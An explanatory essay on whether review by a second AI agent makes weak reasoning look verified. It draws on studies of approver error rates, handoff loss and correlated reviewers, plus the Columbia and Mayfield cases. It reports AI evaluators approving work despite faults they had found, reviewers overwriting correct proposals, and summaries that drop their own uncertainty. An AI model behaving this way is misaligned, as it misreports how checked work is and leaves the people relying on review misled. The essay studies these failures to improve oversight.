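# Does review by a second AI agent let weak reasoning pass as approved work?

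## How drafting and approval are divided among AI agents, and what laundering would mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An agent is such a model with tools, such as a search engine, a file system or a way to run code, that it can keep using until the task is done. Anthropic, in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A multi-agent system puts several agents on one task, often as copies of one model with different instructions. Designers often have a second agent decide whether a piece of work is good enough to pass on, because it may catch what the first one missed. But the second agent may catch very little, while everyone who uses the work afterwards treats it as checked.

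### Who drafts, who approves, and what each one sees

The simplest arrangement has a drafter, which produces the work, and an approver, which accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. Tanveer (2026) built this arrangement in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. One model solves a mathematics problem, and another reads the problem and the solution and answers "accept" or "reject" with a written critique. After a rejection, the drafter revises once. *OrgAgent* (2026) includes a Drafter and a Reviewer in a system organized like a company, alongside agents that play the chief executive, technology officer and operating officer.

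In other systems, a planner breaks the task into steps, an executor carries them out, and the approver can review either the plan or the finished work. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the approver reads the task, the list of tools and the plan before the work starts. In a system for building whole applications, described by a developer at Anthropic in March 2026, the approver opens the running application after the work is done and clicks through it as a user would.

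In Anthropic's research system, an orchestrator divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel, and then combines what they return. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes hierarchical variants of this arrangement in which planners direct other planners, so a finding may pass through several planners before it reaches the user.

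The handoff from one agent to the next usually contains little information. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation and returns only its final message, not the pages it read. The parent may summarise even that message. This is deliberate, since it lets the parent direct dozens of searches without filling its own context, the text it works from. Anthropic's 2025 post nonetheless warns of a "game of telephone" and recommends that subagents save their work in files and pass along references to them.

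Approvers also differ in what they can see. Tanveer's reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of a long solution. The verifier in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) receives the answer, the original task and the supporting reports, and its job is to confirm the answer with independent searches. I expect what an approver can see to matter more than its job title.

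## How drafting and approval are divided among AI agents, and what laundering would mean

An approver can add evidence if it can open a source or run a program, but if it reads only the draft, it can check little more than whether the draft is consistent with itself.

A reviewer's instructions can also favor approval. The plan verifier of Jiang and colleagues defaults to "approved" and requests revision only for a concrete defect that a different plan would fix. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) instructs its reviewer that "no defect found" is the usual answer. Such instructions are reasonable because models that look for faults often flag sound work. But a reader who sees only the word "approved" cannot tell that approval was the default.

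### One report, two levels

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's purchasing officer asks a research system whether a new wound dressing speeds up healing. A subagent finds one trial, which the manufacturer ran on 24 patients, and three web pages that repeat the trial's figure.

| Agent | What it has in front of it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter (a subagent) | The trial and the three web pages | "Four sources report healing about three days faster. The only trial had 24 patients, and the manufacturer ran it." |
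| First approver | The question and the draft | The draft, marked as approved |
| Orchestrator | This draft and six others, all approved | "The dressing shortens healing by about three days (four sources, reviewed)." |
| Second approver | The officer's question and the combined report | The report, marked as approved |

Each step is defensible, since the draft does answer the question without contradicting itself and the orchestrator has to fit seven drafts on a page. But the officer reads a claim backed by four sources and two reviews, while the evidence still comes from 24 patients and a company that sells a dressing.

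Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, recorded a similar run in a simulated sales office. A finance manager mentioned being personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out that limitation, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved.

### Laundering and its three claims

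Laundering means making a claim look better supported than it is by approving or rewriting it without adding evidence. The claim may still be true, but the text sounds more certain than the evidence justifies.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, define laundering more strictly. It occurs when a weakly supported claim crosses a boundary, such as a tool call or another model, and is then treated as well supported, although no step in between has added a new observation or an externally validated rule of inference. In their example, an analyst agent recommends giving a task priority, a validator agent replies that the analysis is correct, and the system files the reply as evidence and changes the claim's status to "validated". They hold that a language model's verdict never counts as an observation, however good the model is.

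That definition is too strict for an experiment because it settles the question before any test is run. If an approver stops most wrong drafts and few right ones, its verdict does carry information. How much depends on its error rates and on what share of the drafts were right to begin with. The definition is still useful for checking whether anything new came in between drafting and approval.

The hypothesis that hierarchies launder weak reasoning bundles together three claims, and each could hold without the others.

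The acceptance claim is that approvers let weak work through. An experimenter can test it by giving an approver drafts of known quality and counting how many weak ones it approves. The developer at Anthropic observed the problem informally when early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then argued that they didn't matter and approved the work. The developer had to rewrite the instructions several times before the evaluator graded reasonably.

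The handoff claim is that passing work on strips out doubt or evidence. The test compares an agent's own judgment with the claims in the next text. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 scenarios about fictional entities, each with several web pages that all trace back to one weak origin. When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 97 of the 100 as weak or circular. When the answering step received only GPT-4o's written briefing, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching the model's own label to the briefing cut that to 3. GPT-4o had made the right judgment but its briefings didn't convey it, and the chain had no approver. The handoff test covered only four older OpenAI models. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 called none of the 100 claims established, but they answered directly from the pages.

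The confidence claim is that an approval makes the next reader more confident than it should be. A clean test would show readers the same drafts with and without the word "approved", and compare the rise in their confidence with the rise, if any, in how often the drafts are right. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. It argues that the next agent receives an uncertain decision in a tidy form, such as a completed form field or a verification verdict, and is more inclined to trust it as a result. In every model tested, downstream overconfidence fell when a signal of the earlier uncertainty was passed on with the work. However, the comparison varied that signal and did not measure the effect of an approval.

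### Two error rates

An approver can err in two directions, and Tanveer's counts show why one number will not do. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite drafted answers to 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, then reviewed them:

| | Approver accepts | Approver rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong (48) | 21 false approvals | 27 errors caught |
| Draft is right (52) | 51 correct approvals | 1 false rejection |

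The false approval rate is the share of wrong drafts that the approver accepts, here 21 of 48, or 44%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects, here 1 of 52, or 2%. The 44% is probably a little high, since 16% of this model's reviews broke off early and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own drafts, its false approval rate was 15% and its false rejection rate was 35%. The two reviewers made 22 and 25 wrong decisions, so a single accuracy figure would make them look nearly alike, even though the first mostly accepted wrong drafts and Flash-Lite mostly rejected correct ones. A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems, accepted 46 of the 48 wrong drafts and all of the correct ones.

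A "false positive" is a rejection of good work in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) but an acceptance of bad work in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The latter, a survey, cites a model-based verifier that leaned towards approval, with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a mathematics test. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, which leaned towards rejection, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

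In a hierarchy, a wrongly approved answer moves up marked as approved, while a wrongly rejected one goes back to the drafter, which may ignore the rejection. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 correct answers. It still kept 15 of them, and the 3 that it changed all became wrong.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

"Review doesn't work" can mean that it makes results worse, that it adds nothing, or that it helps less than its reader assumes.

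Comparing reviewed drafts with the same drafts left unreviewed shows whether review does harm. Tanveer's drafts were 52% accurate without review, 64% after review by gpt-oss-20b, 58% after self-review (a gain small enough to be due to chance) and 52% after review by Llama. No reviewer lowered accuracy, but self-review would have lowered it below 52% if the drafter had accepted all 18 false rejections. Review may therefore have appeared harmless because the drafter seldom acted on bad criticism.

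A fair test of whether a second agent adds anything would compare the pair with a single agent given the same amount of computation, since the single agent might have used it just as well. The pipeline with gpt-oss-20b used 3,511 tokens (word fragments, the usual measure of effort) per problem, against 668 without review, and no condition gave the extra tokens to the drafter alone. The 12-point gain could therefore have come from the second opinion, the additional work, or both. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's application builder, which clearly beat a single agent but cost over 20 times as much. On a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

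In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent teams at equal thinking budgets. On questions that require chaining several facts, one agent matched or beat five team designs at every budget except the smallest. Their theoretical argument is that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context it was written from. Formally, *I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*), where *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything in the single agent's context, *M* is a message written from *C*, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly, and the inequality no longer applies once a second agent fetches its own evidence, because *M* then depends on more than *C*.

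Multiple agents can outperform a single agent given equal effort. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compare the information lost at each handoff with the errors that a single agent makes as its context fills up. They predicted that dividing a bookkeeping task would start to help at about ten steps, and it did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a coordinated set of checkers raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4% on nearly the same token budget as a single checker.

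When review helps less than readers assume, the problem is harder to detect, because accuracy can rise while trust rises faster. Detecting it requires a different reviewer on the same drafts. Llama rejected almost nothing, while gpt-oss-20b rejected over half of the wrong answers, but readers see the same word for approval from both. If readers trust the two approvals equally, they are responding to the label rather than to how well each reviewer screens out wrong answers.

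### What would count against the hypothesis

The acceptance claim would fail if approvers stopped most poorly supported drafts, passed most well supported ones, and did better than a single agent on the same budget. The second condition is needed because an approver that rejects everything never approves a weak claim. Jiao and colleagues checked for this with 96 matched cases in which independent primary records support the claim. The five models that almost never laundered accepted between 79% and 100% of these cases, so blanket caution does not explain their low laundering rates.

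There is already some evidence against the handoff claim, both of warnings surviving the handoff and of later stages repairing the loss. In Ma and colleagues' simulated sales office, the workflow caught 60 of 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer. When Jiao and colleagues attached a correct label in a fixed form, their four older models established none of 400 weak claims and all 384 sound ones, which suggests that the loss depends on how agents write the handoff.

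The confidence claim would be false if approval raised readers' confidence no more than it raised the chance that the draft was right, and if readers were less confident when the approver was weak. If an approver read the dressing trial, found a second, independent one, and left the officer more confident, that would not be laundering.

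## What an approval is worth in theory

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far an approval should raise a reader's confidence. Write *c* for the share of drafts that are correct, *a* for the chance that the approver accepts a correct draft (one minus the false rejection rate) and *f* for the false approval rate. A fraction *ca* of all drafts is then correct and approved, and a fraction (1 − *c*)*f* is wrong and approved anyway, so

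P(correct | approved) = *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

If 80 of 100 drafts are right, an approver that passes 95% of the right drafts and half of the wrong ones approves 76 right drafts and 10 wrong ones, so 88% of approved work is right. If it passes 95% of the wrong drafts too, it approves 19 of them, and 80% of approved work is right, the same as before review. But a reader who believes that the approver catches 90% of errors expects only 2 wrong drafts among 78 approved, and so expects 97% of approved work to be right.

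That reader is 9 percentage points too confident about the first approver's work and 17 points too confident about the work of the approver that passes nearly everything. This gap between belief and fact measures laundering, and it is a failure of calibration. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for agents as a match between stated confidence and actual success rate. The same standard applies to the people who read what agents approve.

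The rule is easier to use with odds. An approval multiplies the odds that a draft is right by *a*/*f*. In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1 and are multiplied by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which gives 7.6 to 1, or 88%. If an approver accepts right and wrong drafts equally often, the multiplier is one and its approval doesn't change the odds, even if its comments are long and thoughtful.

The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If only 40 of the 100 drafts were right, the same approver would pass 38 right and 30 wrong, and an approved draft would be right 56% of the time. Approval is therefore worth least on hard tasks, where people most want a second look. Strictness also matters. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, Flash-Lite's approvals were worth more than gpt-oss-20b's because it gave fewer of them. Flash-Lite approved 41 of its own drafts, of which 34 were right (83%), while gpt-oss-20b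 approved 72 drafts, of which 51 were right (71%).

### When drafter and approver make the same mistakes

The 90% figure may be wrong for real drafts even if the approver caught nine in ten planted errors in a test, because the drafter's own errors may be of a different kind. If both agents run on the same model, or on models trained on much of the same text, the approver will miss some of the drafter's mistakes for the same reason the drafter did.

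Let *s* be the fraction of the drafter's errors that the approver shares, and assume that it accepts all of these. On the remaining errors, it has the false approval rate from the test, *f*₀. Its real false approval rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*₀. If *s* is 60% and *f*₀ is 10%, the real rate is 64%. About 13 of the 20 wrong drafts get through, and 86% of approved work is right, where the reader expects 97%. Making the approver more careful hardly helps, because even if it caught every other error, the 12 shared ones would still pass, and the percentage of approved work that is right would rise by less than a point.

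The same problem arises with more approvers. If a second approver makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, its approval adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 88%. A reader who multiplies the odds by 1.9 for each approval counts the same evidence twice and arrives at 94%.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many separate opinions a group of reviewers amounts to:

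effective number of independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two reviewers' errors, averaged over all pairs. Each reviewer scores 1 on the items it gets wrong and 0 on the items it gets right, and *ρ* is calculated from these scores. When *ρ* is 0, two reviewers' errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and when it is 1, they always coincide. The formula follows because averaging *k* independent scores divides their variance by *k*, while averaging *k* correlated scores divides it only by *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

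Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that a panel of nine AI judges with a correlation *ρ* of 0.391 was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/*ρ*, about 2.6. A pair of reviewers at that correlation would be worth 1.4 votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

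The formula assumes that all pairs of reviewers are about equally correlated. It also treats approvals as votes to be averaged, but in a chain of command each approver can stop a draft, so what matters is how many wrong drafts get past all of them.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to arrange people who screen projects and sometimes err. Each screener accepts a project with probability *p*, which is higher for good projects than for bad ones. In a hierarchy, the lower screener sends the projects it accepts to the higher one, and both must accept a project for it to pass, so its chance of acceptance is *p*². In a polyarchy, a project that one screener rejects can go to the other, and one acceptance is enough, so its chance is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*).

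Hierarchies therefore let through fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones. The table applies both structures to the 100 drafts, with approvers that each pass 95% of right drafts and 50% of wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Right drafts accepted (of 80) | Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted drafts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| Hierarchy of two, independent errors | 72.2 | 5 | 94% |
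| Hierarchy of two, correlation 0.6 | 73.2 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Hierarchy of two, identical errors | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| Polyarchy of two, independent errors | 79.8 | 15 | 84% |

On these assumptions, a second level of approval works well. It halves the number of wrong drafts that get through and rejects about four right ones. To argue that hierarchies must weaken scrutiny, one has to explain which assumption fails.

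The weakest assumption is independence. Multiplying *p* by *p* is valid only if, among drafts of the same quality, the second approver is no more likely to accept a draft when the first has accepted it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, removed this assumption. In their model, each approver's judgment combines a component shared by all approvers with one of its own, and the correlation measures the size of the shared component. As the correlation grows, a hierarchy accepts more bad proposals than *p*² predicts, until at perfect correlation any fixed number of approvers behaves like one.

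The 0.6 in the table is close to what Li and Hai estimated between open models from different families, while repeated runs of a single model were nearly identical. Their estimate describes underlying judgments rather than observed errors, so it does not belong in the effective-votes formula. At 0.6, a second approver still helps, but only about half as much as it would if the approvers were independent.

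Shared errors also limit what adding reviewers can achieve. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argued that enough decision makers, suitably arranged, can decide perfectly however fallible each one is, as long as their decisions are not purely random and cost is no obstacle. But in Li and Hai's model, an unlimited number of reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, would still get about 14% of cases wrong by majority vote. A unanimous vote can even be weaker evidence of quality than a split one if reviewers' errors cluster more tightly on bad drafts than on good ones.

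Sah and Stiglitz's screeners also look at a project once and don't change it. Many AI systems send a rejected draft back and review it again. If the drafter changes nothing of substance and the approver's verdict varies from run to run, the system is effectively a polyarchy, because one approval in any round is enough. An approver that passes half of the wrong drafts on each independent attempt passes 88% of them within three attempts. Correlation helps here, since fewer wrong drafts would pass on resubmission if repeated runs gave nearly identical verdicts.

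### Information cascades

So far each approver has ignored what the earlier ones decided. In practice, a draft often arrives already marked as approved. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out what happens when sensible people take such marks into account.

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability *p*, above one half. Everyone sees what the earlier people did, but not the signals they had.

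The first person follows their private signal, and the second can work out from the first person's choice what that signal was. If the second person's own signal matches, they make the same choice. If it differs, the two signals cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin. Suppose both have adopted. A third person with a bad signal reasons that the first signal was certainly good and the second probably was, and adopts as well. The third person would have adopted with either signal, so the fourth person learns nothing new from this choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. This is an informational cascade, in which people rationally follow their predecessors whatever their own information shows.

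If each person's signal is right 75% of the time, the model's formulas give an 81% chance of ending in the correct cascade and a 19% chance that everyone after the first few people agrees on the wrong answer. An endless line of people therefore does only slightly better than one person alone, although pooling their signals would almost certainly give the right answer. If a chain of approvals worked the same way, the tenth approval would carry no more information than the third.

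A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can overturn it. Bikhchandani and his co-authors calculated the effect of occasionally adding, at random, a new public signal no more accurate than a private one. An average of one such signal per 1,000 people raises the chance of being in the correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. An approver that opens a source and passes on what it found would help in the same way.

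The order of decisions matters too. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows and adds no information. A better-informed person who decides later can break a wrong cascade, because they have more reason to trust their own private signal. The paper suggests that it may be best for the best-informed person to decide last, though it is hard to see how that order would arise on its own. A designer of AI agents can choose it by making the stronger model the approver, whereas pairing a strong drafter with a cheap reviewer reverses it.

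AI approvers only partly fit the model. Everyone in the model has a private signal whose errors are independent of everyone else's. An approver has something similar only if it gathers its own evidence. But a draft usually contains reasons, which convey more than a bare "adopt". When people in the model can see their predecessors' signals, a long enough run of contrary signals changes what they do.

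The model also assumes that people weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and language models don't. In 2025, *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* adapted the cascade task for nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weight of 1 was the rational benchmark. When every signal was only 55% accurate, the language models relied too much on others, giving other advisers' decisions a weight of about 1.55 and their own signal 0.81. When signals were 67% or 70% accurate, they gave every source a weight below 1.

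By contrast, the agents in *Steering the Herd* (2025) overreacted to private signals that contradicted their existing beliefs, so they needed a stronger public belief than a Bayesian would before joining a cascade. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose and rated items from a shared catalogue, and later agents saw earlier agents' recommendations as popularity counts. The title states the paper's conclusion, but choosing from a catalogue is quite different from checking a draft. Cascades among approvers are therefore a real possibility, but the theory cannot show how common they are.

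### Formal and real authority

A superior can also do best by following a subordinate. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about the options keeps the right to overrule a subordinate but does better not to use it.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first, at least one of which is disastrous. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project that suits her best, which earns *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project that suits him best, which earns her *αB* on average, where *α* (alpha) measures how far their interests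 agree. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort

If *B* is 100, *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8, a superior who accepts proposals she knows nothing about earns 77.6 before the cost of her effort, while one who refuses whatever she hasn't examined earns 20. Rubber-stamping is therefore rational in this case. It is also self-reinforcing, because the superior gains less from checking when the subordinate is better informed and his interests are closer to hers. A superior with too many decisions also checks each one less and endorses more poor projects.

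The superior in this model knows that she has checked nothing, so nobody is misled. Weak reasoning starts to pass as approved work when a third person mistakes her signature for a second opinion. Even if it was sensible for her to sign, her signature reflects only the subordinate's information.

An AI approver fits parts of this model well. Its token budget is limited, and an orchestrator that has to combine seven drafts is overloaded in the model's sense. The conflict of interest fits less well, since designers usually give both agents the same goal, but *α* can stand for how closely the drafter's preferred answer matches what the user needs.

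The assumption that fails most clearly is that only an informed subordinate makes a proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate either knows what every project is worth or knows nothing, and if he knows nothing he prefers to admit it, because a blind guess might be disastrous. A language model that has found nothing useful may still write a fluent draft. Suppose that an uninformed drafter always proposes something, and that each such proposal, if accepted, reduces the superior's payoff by *L* on average. Accepting unexamined work is then worth *eαB* − (1 − *e*)*L*. If the drafter is informed 90% of the time, this value is negative only when *L* exceeds 720. If the drafter is informed 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 120.

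The superior in the model also knows when she is uninformed. An approver that doesn't know when it is uninformed can do harm by overruling. If a weak approver accepted 70% of the right drafts and half of the wrong ones among the 100 drafts, it would reject 24 right drafts and 10 wrong ones, so most of its objections would be mistaken. If each rejection replaced the draft with something worse, users would be better off without the approver.

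*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested review with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The drafter had to choose, from seven policies, the one with the best overall result among those that satisfied a binding constraint. When the reviewer's recommendations took effect automatically, each model replaced 85 of 96 proposals that were correct by design with worse ones. When Qwen reviewed its own proposals, it corrected 2 and spoiled 7, which is worse than no review. Mistral corrected 6 of its own and spoiled 4.

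Aghion and Tirole raise in a footnote an option between obeying the reviewer and ignoring it. If the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning that the superior can verify it without effort or expense, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve a project until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the disastrous one. She still doesn't know which project is best, but her approval now guarantees that the project isn't the disastrous one.

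Ali tested a similar rule for the reviewer, which could overrule the drafter only if a program-checked record showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the replacement did not. This protected every correct proposal, but it also blocked improvements to proposals that met the constraint and were only second-best. In another task, choosing among public projects, the lost improvements were large. With Qwen as the reviewer, the restriction did more good than harm on proposals that met the constraint only if more than 46% of them were already correct. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%.

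## What research on human organisations found about superiors and subordinates' reports

Large human organizations have the same problem. A director cannot read every file, so subordinates read them and pass up their conclusions without the evidence. The director can then judge a conclusion only by judging the person who drew it. March and Simon call this passing of conclusions without evidence "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958).

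Some absorption is unavoidable, because a superior who reopened every file would be redoing the subordinate's job. Most of it is probably harmless. It becomes laundering when a report leaves out the doubts along with the evidence, which can happen without anyone lying. Experiments with auditors show part of how this happens. Two official inquiries, into a space shuttle accident and a wrongful arrest, traced in much more detail how real conclusions passed through an organization.

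### What an audit partner reads

In two experiments in *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998), auditors decided whether they had substantial doubt about a client's ability to stay in business. The experiments divided the work as an audit firm does. Seniors, the experienced members of the field team who examine a client's records, made an initial decision and then documented the evidence. Partners, who answer for the audit, made the final decision from what the seniors had filed.

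Once the seniors had made a decision, it biased which evidence they recognized. The partners' decisions, in turn, depended on the order in which the seniors had arranged the evidence. So a partner could read every page carefully and still be following the senior's argument. A different order might make a partner more doubtful, so this doesn't mean that partners approve too readily. But a file is a weaker check than it looks if its author decided before compiling it, and an AI drafter that writes its answer first and then collects sources works in the same sequence.

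Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2006), in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, found that the format of an audit review influenced how preparers documented their work, and that the documentation then influenced the reviewers' judgments. An approver's performance therefore depends partly on the drafter's earlier choices.

Some reviews are poor. *Inappropriate Audit Partner Behavior* (1996) reports a mail survey of a national sample of audit partners and senior managers. About a quarter had seen at least one inadequate review of working papers, although a large majority had never seen four of the five kinds of misconduct in the questionnaire. The first figure is the share of respondents who had ever seen such a review, so it is weak evidence of what share of reviews are inadequate.

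### The doubts about Columbia's wing

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers what people at NASA knew about the strike during the 16-day flight and whom they told.

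Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. They reported to Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support room. McCormack reported to the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired.

On January 17, before any analysis had started, shuttle program managers shared their belief that the foam strike posed no safety problem. The engineers' first results suggested otherwise, but the engineers themselves were the first to soften them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a Boeing analyst ran Crater, a program that predicts impact damage. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, which suggested that hot gas might burn through the wing during re-entry. The engineers judged that the real damage would be milder, partly because they considered Crater conservative and partly because it did not account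 for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. That judgment may have been fair for the small projectiles in Crater's database, but this piece of foam was about 400 times larger.

The engineers put their reasoning on a slide and wrote in its title that the test data indicated "conservatism". They put the mismatch in size, which they then believed to be 640-fold, at the very bottom. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, suggested that it would have been better to state the "irrelevance" of the models in the title.

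From there the doubts can be followed upward, as the Board's documents record them:

| When | Who passed it on | What was left of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the engineers' team, by email | Outcomes range from acceptable to "horrible", and without better pictures the analyses will stay very uncertain |
| January 24, 7:00 | The team, briefing McCormack | Nobody knows where the foam hit, and Crater is far outside its data, but the analysis shows no threat to the flight |
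| January 24, 8:00 | McCormack, to the managers | Size, location and angle are uncertain and one case is unfinished, but the analysis doesn't indicate a burn-through |
| The same meeting | Ham, summing up | No burn-through, so a matter of repairs after landing |
| January 24, 8:59 | The support room's log | There "appears to be no safety of flight issue" |
| Afterwards | The official minutes | The strike does not appear |

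The 7:00 briefing took 40 minutes, and the managers spent about three on its contents. The most damaging change, though, was a small one in wording. The engineers had concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger. McCormack told the managers that his people did not see a safety problem "yet" in anything they had looked at, and Ham restated this as there being no safety problem. This treated a failure to find danger as evidence that there was none. By Bayes' rule, if an analysis is unlikely to find a danger that exists, its failure to find one barely changes the odds of safety.

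McCormack did mention three kinds of uncertainty to the managers responsible for the decision. He left out the worst kind, describing Crater as the engineers' official tool without saying how far beyond its intended use they had applied it. But the managers asked no technical questions even about the doubts he did raise. The handoff was therefore only part of the failure, since a warning can be passed on and still have no effect on the person who receives it.

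One reason may be that NASA had already given the astronauts an answer before the managers heard the evidence. Late on January 23, less than eight hours before the engineers' briefing, a flight director emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Another official told the managers about this reassurance roughly 25 minutes before McCormack spoke at their meeting.

The conclusion then affected what evidence NASA collected. On January 29, two headquarters officials discussed an offer to have the military take pictures of the shuttle. One of them, William Readdy, accepted the offer only at low priority because the Mission Management Team had found no threat to the flight, and nobody took the pictures. This is a particularly harmful form of the confidence claim, because the approval added no evidence and became a reason not to gather any.

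Foam from the same part of the tank had come off two flights before Columbia's, and managers had cleared the next flight by restating older assessments of foam loss. Ham attended that review and did not object. During Columbia's flight she looked at the argument again and called it "lousy" in an email. The Board concluded that the review had rubber-stamped the case for flying.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's evidence suggests that managers did not listen well, but also that engineers were not fully candid. On January 27 an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that the strike posed no threat to the flight, and all of them said yes. Most engineers still wanted pictures, but had given up trying to show that they were "mandatory", as management required. They could hardly have shown this, since they needed the pictures to show how serious the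 damage was. The Board called this an inverted burden of proof, because NASA was asking its engineers to prove danger when it should have asked for proof of safety.

The engineers also withheld information themselves. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. Robert Daugherty, an engineer at another NASA center, simulated landings with two flat tires. He sent the favorable results to a wide group of engineers and the most unfavorable ones only to his own management and a few others. Anyone higher up who relied on the widely circulated results would have seen a biased sample of his findings, although each result was accurate.

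Ham's own account is compatible with much of this. *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (Harwood, 2003) reports that she told a press conference she never received a formal request for satellite pictures. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference with Linda Hamm*, she attributes the problem to a breakdown somewhere between engineering management and the shuttle program. The Board counted three separate requests, none addressed to her, but it also found that she had ordered a halt to one manager's approach to the Defense Department. The engineers heard that the program wanted no pictures and took this as the answer to their own request, although it was partly an answer to someone else's.

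Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who wrote most of one chapter of the Board's report, calls such gaps between layers of an organization "structural secrecy". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) discusses this idea alongside her better-known one, the "normalization of deviance", in which people start treating an anomaly as normal because they have lived with it before. Both can happen without anyone deliberately concealing anything.

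The Board investigated a disaster after it had happened. People in every hierarchy shorten reports, and nobody counted how often NASA's managers cut a 40-minute briefing to three minutes without losing anything important. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often doubts disappear, though it is good evidence of how they can.

### A fingerprint that four examiners matched

After bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, the Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a plastic bag. On March 19 the FBI's laboratory matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents watched him around the clock and arrested him on May 6. On May 19 the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield left detention the next day. These dates come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of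 the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

The match appeared to have excellent support. An examiner named Green found Mayfield through a database search. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, looked at the results and agreed, and Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, later agreed too.

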